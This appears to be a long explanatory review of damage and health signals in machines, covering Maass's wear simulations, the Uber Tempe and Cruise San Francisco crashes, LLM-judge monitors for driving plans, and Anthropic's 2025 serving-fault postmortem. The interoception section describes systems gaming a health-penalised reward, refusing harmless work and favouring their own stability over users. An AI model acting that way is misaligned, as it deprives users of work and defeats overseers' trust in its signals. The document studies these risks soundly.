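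Most of the gain depends on lasting memory. Workers that kept only the latest reading gained about one year, and as little as half a year depending on how the software broke ties between equally good mixes. They went back to heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career, while workers with a lasting memory never did.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with Maass's case. Workers who spared their knees from the start, with no signal, lasted almost two years longer than those with signal and memory, although they produced less. A fixed plan based on the trade's typical knee loads did better still. When tuned on other simulated workers, it could match the career length of workers with signal and memory, with an output of 37.0. Maass excludes such plans from his main comparison because a person entering the trade would not know which work is gentlest. That may be fair for a person,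 but a manufacturer can give every new robot what it learned from earlier ones. When Maass tested agents trained beforehand on many simulated lives, the signal had a much smaller effect, adding only 0.65 years and reducing output by 0.54.

The gain also depends on how severe the wear is. To choose among three levels, Maass compared early exits at each level with disability pensions among 325,549 Swedish construction workers, and only the middle level was reasonably close. At the mildest level, the signal and memory added 1.5 years but reduced output by 0.7, because knees rarely fail at that level and caution prevents little. When a work rule capped everyone's kneeling, the result reversed, and workers with the signal lost about one year on average, with 43.6% of them having shorter careers.

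### Where memory costs more than it saves

In another simulation, Maass gave the signal to a robot that lifts patients and must retire when its safety certification lapses. Across 500 simulated robots, the signal raised average service from 51.5 to 323.3 months and roughly quadrupled output. A cautious plan without the signal reached 167.5 months, so in this simulation the signal extended service far more than caution alone did.

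Adding the memory shortened the robot's service by 34 months, to 289. The robot measures the strain on each motor and has a table of how heavily each activity loads each motor, so it can estimate the strain from work it has never done and find its gentlest activity without the memory. That activity made up 5% of its work with no signal, 24% with the signal, and 44% with both the signal and the memory. Maass attributes the lost months to this excess caution.

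A lasting memory can also make false alarms more harmful. The memory in Maass's trained agents permanently stores the worst reading for each situation, and offsets it with a record of the times the agent was in that situation and nothing went wrong. But an agent that avoids harmless work because of one false reading can't build up that record unless it does similar work, so the false alarm could keep it from useful work for years.

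In another of Maass's simulations, a rover gained little from the signal. Its baseline service was 120.1 months, to which a cautious plan added 181.2 months without the signal and the signal added only 14.6 more. The rover's wear follows directly from its workload, and in 87% of the runs the order of wear among its parts was settled in the first month. Later readings showed how worn the rover was, but not which part to spare.

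Maass concludes that a damage signal pays only under three conditions:

- The threat is unpredictable for the individual machine. Otherwise a fixed schedule does the same job, as it nearly does for the rover.
- It is cheap to avoid, so that gentler work gives up little output.
- It is expensive to ignore, because the machine still has valuable service ahead of it.

He derives them in a simplified model of sudden incidents. Let *p* be the monthly chance of another incident with gentle work, *p*⁺ the chance with heavy work, *L* the cost of an incident and *c* the output lost each month by switching. After a first incident, switching pays if

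*c* < (*p*⁺ − *p*)*L*

For instance, if heavy work raises the monthly risk of an incident from 1% to 14%, and an incident causes a loss of 20 units, it is worth giving up as much as 2.6 units a month to avoid heavy work.

Maass predicted that signal and memory would both matter wherever all three conditions held, and built a simulated fleet of machines to test this. Each machine has a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous, and its third incident destroys it. Trained agents lost 15% of their machines with both signal and memory, 55% without the signal, and 53% without the memory. Maass based the way incidents escalate on field data from disk drives, but made up the work and gave all eight kinds nearly equal value, so agents lost little by avoiding one. Agents trained with a different method avoided every loss without the memory component, probably because they could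 use their own recent actions and readings instead.

Maass verified all three conditions only in the fleet simulation. He acknowledges that the floor-laying simulation does not meet the "expensive to ignore" condition for a single worker, yet the signal still helped. The conditions are therefore a better guide to sudden incidents than to gradual wear.

### Health scores for ageing hardware

Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, propose a broader kind of signal. A machine would score the health of its power, sensing, memory and computation subsystems, each from 1 (fully healthy) to 0 (failed). As the scores fell, it would switch to smaller AI models, plan less far ahead and drop tasks of lower value. It would move from normal operation to saving resources, and finally to running only a minimal set of core functions.

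The proposal addresses both kinds of monitoring error: missing signs of ageing, which leads a machine to attempt work it can no longer do, and overestimating them, which puts it into safe mode too early and wastes its remaining capacity. Chin and colleagues also want the scores tracked together, because subsystems often age from a shared cause. Heat, for example, wears out batteries and makes processors less reliable. Tracking the scores together could reveal a joint decline before any single score looks alarming.

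A health score shows which subsystem is in trouble and how badly, but not which activity is responsible, so the machine still needs a way to work out what to stop doing. Maass's findings are also in tension with Chin and colleagues' argument that hardware ages predictably and that this should guide behaviour. If ageing were predictable, a schedule written in advance would capture most of the benefit, as it did for the rover. The scores would be useful mainly where individual machines age differently from the forecast.

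Chin and colleagues have not published results for this proposal. They mention simulations of a marine vehicle but give no figures. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, tested a narrower version in simulation. Their software estimates the health of each robot joint from recent movements and commands, and the controller uses the estimates to shift effort between weak and healthy joints. On walking robots and a robot arm, it outperformed controllers without health estimates, including ones trained with weakened joints, on the main measures.

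### When the health signal becomes the goal

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes an architecture based on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. It distinguishes interoceptive variables from passive telemetry. A battery reading that only appears on an engineer's screen is telemetry, but it becomes interoceptive when it helps determine what the robot does next. The framework combines keeping internal variables within a safe range, predicting when they will leave it, and exploring without putting them at risk. Candia-Rivera does not claim that such machines would have experiences, and describes the framework as conceptual and not yet fully validated.

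Once an internal signal influences learning, a system may learn to improve the signal at the expense of its task. Candia-Rivera warns of three forms this can take. The system may find strategies that improve its internal measurements while serving users worse. It may become so averse to risk that it refuses harmless work. Or it may put its own stability ahead of the person it is supposed to help, for example by cutting short a strenuous task.

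One of his own formulas shows how this could happen:

reward = task reward − λ × health cost

Suppose that spraying a steep row earns the orchard robot 10 points and strains its motors by 3. With λ at 2, the row is worth 4 points, so the robot sprays it. If λ is raised to 5, the row is worth −5 and the robot scores higher by staying parked. It could also raise its score by favouring movements that strain the motors but barely register on the sensor. Candia-Rivera suggests that the penalty may stop task success from offsetting severe internal damage, but at any fixed λ a large enough task reward will outweigh a given health cost.

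His safeguards are to tie internal variables to external safety rules and task requirements, limit their influence, separate the monitoring from the part that chooses actions, and audit the system for signs of gaming. But the formula makes health signals direct reward targets, which the separation is meant to prevent.

Under Maass's ceiling, the simulated floor layer gets no credit for pushing the signal below the ceiling, so it has no incentive to stay idle. But a worker can still meet the ceiling while its body is being damaged. The forgetful worker who switched from floors to carpet satisfied the rule because the harm from laying carpet was missing from the record, even though its knee kept wearing down.

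Chin and colleagues also worry that a machine that changes its behaviour according to its own health estimates could make serious decisions its designers neither expected nor authorised. They want explicit, auditable criteria for each change of mode, with human oversight wherever possible. Oversight may be hardest in the final mode, when the machine communicates less often to save its remaining power.

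## The Uber test car of 2018, which held back an alarm to avoid false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car with a gap in its short-term memory struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

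### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
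| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

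The car slowed slightly before the alert, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### A changing label as a warning sign

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects of its type, such as following a lane. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or, once a label had lasted a moment, that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the road.

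Even a correct label might not have been enough. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and measuring their movement. The NTSB considers this weakness foreseeable, because Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers and the operators met them routinely.

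The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It monitored itself, and a problem as minor as a data-recording fault could make it sound an alert and hand back control. But it had no alarm for unstable perception.

The changing labels were a usable signal. A vehicle does not turn into a bicycle, so at least some of the labels had to be wrong, and a monitor could have detected this without determining which label was right. Suppose a monitor raised an alarm whenever the label of one continuously tracked object changed three times within two seconds. The label changed 5.2, 4.2 and about 3.8 seconds before impact, so the third change would have triggered the alarm. The alarm could have been a structured signal reporting an object about 240 feet ahead on the left, moving towards the car's lane, whose label had been unstable for the past 1.4 seconds and whose predicted path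 was therefore unreliable.

That would have left time to brake gently. Braking at 2 metres per second squared from that moment, less than a third of the software's limit, would have cut the car's speed at the crossing point to about 24 mph. The car would also have arrived almost a second later, when the woman would have been further across.

Whether such a monitor would be practical depends on how often labels change for harmless objects, and the NTSB gives no figures for this. If the labels of distant signs and parked cars also change often, the monitor would raise many false alarms. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company probably had enough recordings to validate a threshold.

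After the crash, Uber fixed the cause by changing its software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. This is encouraging, but Uber was testing the software on a crash it already knew about.

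### What the one-second delay used up

Uber called the delay "action suppression". The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If preventing a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert her when the second began.

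Afterwards, if braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The delay served to confirm the alarm, so it reduced the time left to respond. Of the 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact, the software took 4.4 to recognise the emergency and 1.0 to confirm it. That left the operator 0.2 seconds to react to the alert. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging.

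It was already too late for the car to stop when the delay began. Within the software's limits on braking and jerk, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, so the response deadline, when it had to start braking, was about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency a full second after that deadline.

The confirmation rule also had a logical problem. The software began suppression only when braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. If a real obstacle stayed in the path, it would be closer after the one-second delay, and the same braking would be even less able to prevent the collision. The software would then give a late alert and slow the car gently. It would brake hard after the delay only if something had changed, for example because the obstacle had moved.

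Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The main reason is the jerk limit, under which braking takes more than a second to reach full strength. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The harm came from the software's late recognition of the danger, combined with the delay, the jerk limit and the rule against braking only to lessen a crash.

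### The case for holding back

Uber told investigators that it introduced suppression because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres when there was no hazard. The concern was reasonable because alarms about rare emergencies tend to be false, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not give the causes, so it is unclear whether needless braking was to blame.

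The Board accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining suppression with the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable, because the two together removed protection the car needed.

False alarms also matter much less for a warning sound than for hard braking, which can cause a crash when it isn't needed. A needless chime is an annoyance to the operator, so Uber could have set a much lower threshold for it. Instead, Uber withheld the alert until the one-second delay was over, even though it relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

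After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about busier roads and higher speeds.

### The operator and the disabled Volvo system

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause, and attributed that failure to distraction by her phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The Board estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to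 prevent the crash.

Contributing causes included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The Board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In effect, Uber relied on a person to confirm the software's alarms and had no real-time check on whether that person was watching. The Board also cited the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

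The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

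Those simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed considerably. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of the difference came from what each system did after it detected the danger. Uber and Volvo later solved both technical conflicts, and the Volvo system stayed on when testing resumed.

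### What UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in a lane while the driver remains available to take over. The system must continuously check itself for failures and confirm that it is performing properly. For example, the regulation suggests verifying, after the car starts, that the sensors have detected an object at least as far away as their declared range. This would reveal a sensor that is switched on but can no longer detect objects at that distance.

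When the driver must take over, the system issues a request called a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately. Ten seconds is longer than the entire Tempe sequence, but the regulation has a separate rule for imminent collisions, which requires the car to brake at full power if necessary. The regulation would not have applied in Tempe, because it covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

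In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice on identical rules because two international agreements cover different groups of countries. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China, has no such arrangement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new regulation under the 1958 agreement as number 185.

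The rules were probably not yet in force in early October 2026. A UN official quoted by The Korea Herald expected them to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the wait at roughly one month. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement because it gives countries six months to object.

According to WAM, the new rules require cars to drive at least as well as a competent human and to record safety-relevant data. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and monitor how their vehicles perform after release. This monitoring tracks the vehicles' record in service, unlike a self-monitor, which has to react within a second. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft for the 1998 agreement relies on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence,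 instead of a single performance figure. A manufacturer that wanted a delay like Uber's would presumably have to defend it in the safety case.

### Can a monitor keep up with ten plans a second?

Some newer driving models produce a short written explanation with each planned path, which a monitor can check. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. Their monitors compare the explanation with the path and raise an alarm if, for example, the model writes that it will keep its lane but plans a path that leaves it. At ten plans a second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds to check each one.

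The team used 100 recorded plans with reliable explanations. Human annotators had labeled 26 of these plans inconsistent. One monitor used fixed rules to compare the explanation with the path. The others gave the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane to a separate AI model, called the judge.

| Monitor | Inconsistent plans flagged (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per check |
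|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 as judge | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judge | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 21 | 4 | not measured |

The fixed rules were easily fast enough but missed most of the inconsistent plans. DeepSeek was much more accurate, but its median check would have taken up two thirds of the 5.6 seconds available in Tempe. Many copies running in parallel could check every plan, but each verdict would still arrive almost four seconds late. Jev, which picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing out its reasoning, came close to the required rate, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the consistent plans. One in twenty of its checks took 156 milliseconds or longer. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary, because successive plans overlap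 by several seconds.

Checking plans for inconsistency with their explanations also misses some dangers. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and the monitors with lane information flagged seven of them, whichever judge they used. The other two plans matched their explanations. The Tempe car's plan could also have passed such a check, since a plan to continue along the lane fits the belief that nothing is in the way. The monitors also need sound explanations, and a third of the 150 that the team first collected were unsound. The tests used recordings, so they do not show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

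Yu and colleagues also tried a much shorter version of Uber's delay, raising an alarm only if the monitor flagged two plans in a row. They tested it with Qwen on the 92 plans that had enough history. False alarms fell from 16 to 2, which raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but the monitor caught only 15 of the 25 inconsistent plans (60%) instead of 22 (88%). With a monitor fast enough to keep up, the second check would add only a tenth of a second. Waiting for a third flag reduced the detection rate to 44% without making the alarms more reliable.

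## The Cruise robotaxi of 2023, which detected a collision but misclassified it

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Its software detected the collision at once but misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and its rules for side impacts required it to pull over.

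The details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical appendix by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, redacted parts of the appendix, and filed them with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines and recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible. Quinn Emanuel mainly examined why Cruise had not told regulators plainly about the dragging, a failure that led California to suspend the company's driverless permit.

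### From the first impact to the final stop

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk ahead, against the signal |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side collision |
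| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | | Traction control responds to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest after about 20 feet |

The car reached 7.7 mph while it was dragging her. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

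The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Within a second after the Nissan hit her, the software's tracking of her became intermittent.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. The software started braking about half a second after this deadline. Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the deadline. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, connects the half-second delay to the trade-off between avoiding unnecessary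 braking and reacting quickly to real obstacles.

### How a wrong location led to the wrong response

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company sent to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that after a collision the software decided whether to stay still or pull over based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. An alarm that reported only "collision" would not have given the software enough information to decide. The car's alarm already included these details, but part of that information was wrong.

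The software handled uncertainty about the object well because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles. So its response did not change when it lost track of the woman's classification.

The software had no such safeguard for uncertainty about the location. To locate an impact, it looked up where it had been tracking objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close that the lidars, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It also used the location to estimate severity, so that estimate was wrong too, and the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

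A map error then contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop when pulling over, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map. The software therefore rejected the spot, and the car moved off to find another.

The rule was questionable even for real side impacts, because someone hit by the side of a car can still end up under its wheels. Koopman criticises the decision to let the car move after any impact that might have involved a pedestrian.

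### What the software did not combine

Several parts of the car registered evidence of the woman's position or of something wrong underneath:

| Source | What it registered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | A pedestrian in the next lane, then only intermittent detections | The software lost her track and never regained it |
| Detection of occupied space | Something directly ahead, presumed to be a person | The car braked and steered right |
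| Collision detection | Contact, wrongly located at the side | The car stopped, then pulled over |
| Anti-lock brakes | A disturbance as the front wheel ran over her | The planned response did not change |
| Left side camera | Her feet and lower legs, from impact to final stop | The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them |
| Traction control | Wheel slip caused by her body resisting the car | The car kept pulling over |
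| Wheel-speed comparison | The left rear wheel out of step with the others | The car stopped |

The car braked because something was in front of it, then registered a side impact a quarter of a second later. Both detections could have been correct if there had been two objects, but a monitor that compared them could reasonably have flagged the impact location as doubtful.

The car finally stopped because of another misdiagnosis. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, its internal checks reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. The left rear wheel was actually spinning on the woman's leg, according to a passage quoted by The Autopian. The car responded correctly only because it was also supposed to stop for a failed sensor. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls the stop immediate, but it took three seconds, and Koopman identifies it with a setting that slows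 the car gradually.

Cruise sorted such faults into five levels, from a minor problem that could wait until the end of the shift to one that required a quick stop in the lane. The levels described how well the car could still drive, not whether driving was safe for the people around it, who could be trapped under a car in perfect working order. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, in this narrow sense, that could have contributed to the crash.

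### The fields of a structured alarm

An alarm needs at least five fields to support a choice like this one. The table gives a cautious default for each field and shows what the field could have contained when the car first stopped, using only information the car's systems had already registered.

| Field | Possible content at 1.78 seconds | Default when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Collision with something other than a vehicle; a pedestrian was nearby | Assume that it was a person |
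| Location | Side according to collision detection, but the car had braked for something in front | Assume the location that makes moving most dangerous |
| Confidence | High that contact occurred, low for its location | Treat an unsupported value as low confidence |
| Time | Contact 1.78 seconds ago, wheel disturbance 1.55 seconds ago | Assume that the danger continues |
| What remains unknown | Where the person is now; possibly under the car | Do not move until someone or something has settled this |

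The alarm would then have reported that the car had probably hit a pedestrian 1.8 seconds earlier, that the impact location was uncertain, and that the pedestrian's current position was unknown, possibly under the car. It would have instructed the car to remain stationary and request help.

Each field in the alarm needs its own confidence score. A single score of 95% could be based on near-certainty that the car had hit something and hide that the location was little better than a guess. Severity can be calculated from the fields, but the result should reflect their uncertainty. If a frontal impact would be severe and the software cannot rule one out, it should not choose the milder estimate.

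The last field prevents a missing detection from being treated as evidence that the road is empty. After the impact, the software had no reliable track of the woman, which was not evidence that she was clear of the car. Koopman proposes that before any such movement, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car.

### Choosing a response when a field is uncertain

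The software does not have to be sure that someone is under the car before it stays put. Let *q* be the probability that someone is there, *H* the harm of moving in that case, and *C* the harm of staying still until somebody has checked. If moving is otherwise harmless, staying is better whenever

*qH* > *C*

Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane during a check. The car should then stay still if the probability of dragging someone is above 0.1%. The ratio is invented, but staying still would have been the better choice in the San Francisco crash even with a much smaller one, because the car had just hit a presumed pedestrian and could not locate her.

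Staying still also leaves the car able to pull over a minute later. In Tempe, a one-second confirmation delay used up time in which the car could have braked. The Cruise car had already stopped, so a delay to check would have done little harm. The software requested guidance from Cruise's remote assistance centre, but the car started moving 0.05 seconds after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

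Waiting for a person would not have guaranteed the right decision. According to interview notes, one remote operator described the pedestrian on the car's hood and audible bumps, yet Cruise's response team first rated the crash as minor. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that operator, and the investigation did not establish exactly what the remote team saw (Fortune, 2024). The first video the car sent them lasted three seconds. An operator with only a short clip and the label "side collision" might well approve a pull-over. It would be safer for the car to send the side camera's view with the question "Where is the pedestrian?" and stay still until the operator can answer it.

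### The software change

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. It had developed an update that, according to the company, would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming driverless operations.

Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new version makes its decision. It may locate impacts more accurately, or it may stay still when the location is uncertain. Better location estimates would fix the known error, but a cautious default would also protect against errors that nobody has found yet.

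After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of a crash that early would be about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and about 40% at one per 10 million. One crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it makes the optimistic end of the range less plausible. Because these collisions are so rare, it is impractical to validate the fix through road driving alone, so the evidence has to come mostly from simulations and staged tests.

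### When staying still is dangerous

San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led to the immediate pull-over, although the only reason the investigators give is the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though despite the name, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

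A stationary car can delay an ambulance, and on a fast road another vehicle may run into it. Abrupt stops are dangerous too. In an investigation of hard braking, NHTSA found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* records that Cruise later recalled its software over unexpected braking. These braking cases are weaker evidence about the risks posed by a car that has already stopped after hitting someone.

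The number of needless stops also depends on when the rule applies. A car that stayed still whenever its software was unsure of anything would constantly block roads, but a rule that applies only after a collision with a possible pedestrian would rarely take effect, as long as the collision detector seldom raises false alarms. The rule would not affect most complaints about blocked lanes.

The car should still move in some cases. After a collision between two vehicles on a motorway, with no pedestrian detected before or after, pulling over may well be safer. If the car has stopped on a railway crossing with a train approaching, *C* is very large, and moving may be right even if someone could be underneath. The software should need positive evidence that staying put is dangerous before it moves, not just a general preference for clear lanes. In San Francisco, the car was on a street with a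 25 mph limit, already in the outermost lane, and the Nissan had stopped beside it.

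## Wrong computation without an error message in language-model services and training clusters

In Tempe and San Francisco, the cars' software at least detected that something was in the way. A language model can give worse answers for weeks without any server producing an error message, and a chip in a training cluster can return a wrong number that every other machine accepts.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

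Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers in August and September 2025 to three faults in the software that serves the models.

| Fault | Cause | Start | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
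| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers made very unlikely words probable | 25 August | No figure given | Rolled back 2 September |
| Lost words | New code for choosing words triggered a compiler bug on TPUs | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | No figure given | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

For each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, Claude computes a probability for every candidate, and a fast approximate routine picks out the most probable ones. The compiler bug, which had the longest history, sometimes made this routine drop the most probable candidate, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August 2025, when engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which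 operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

In early September, Anthropic said in a public notice that the misrouting affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025). But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Heavy use explains much of the difference. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

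The requests were not independent, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

### Why users noticed before the evaluations did

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, so the detection delay for the misrouting was about three weeks. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, the company had mitigations in place for all the causes it had found.

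The evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. One wrong word partway through a solution may not change the final answer, which is all that many benchmarks score. The evaluations were also noisy, so a small drop in scores could be mistaken for chance. They did not run continuously on the live service either, and an evaluation that reaches a correctly configured server cannot detect that other users' requests are going to the wrong server.

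The causes were then hard to find because the symptoms differed across hardware. The corrupted output affected only TPU servers, where an English question might get an answer containing Thai characters. Misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests to the version of Claude that Google sells, and peaked at 0.18% of requests to Amazon's. Together, the complaints looked like random deterioration with no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a routine load-balancing change that day, which had sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers had few examples to work from.

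### How an average hides a local fault

Suppose a hypothetical service runs on 500 servers. A healthy server gives a bad answer 4% of the time, but four servers, or 0.8% of the total, have a fault and give a bad answer 40% of the time. The average across the fleet is

0.992 × 4% + 0.008 × 40% ≈ 4.3%

An evaluation that spreads 1,000 questions over the fleet has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so nobody would notice a rise of 0.3 points. The evaluation would need about 42,000 questions for the rise to reach three standard errors, and the engineers still wouldn't know which servers to repair.

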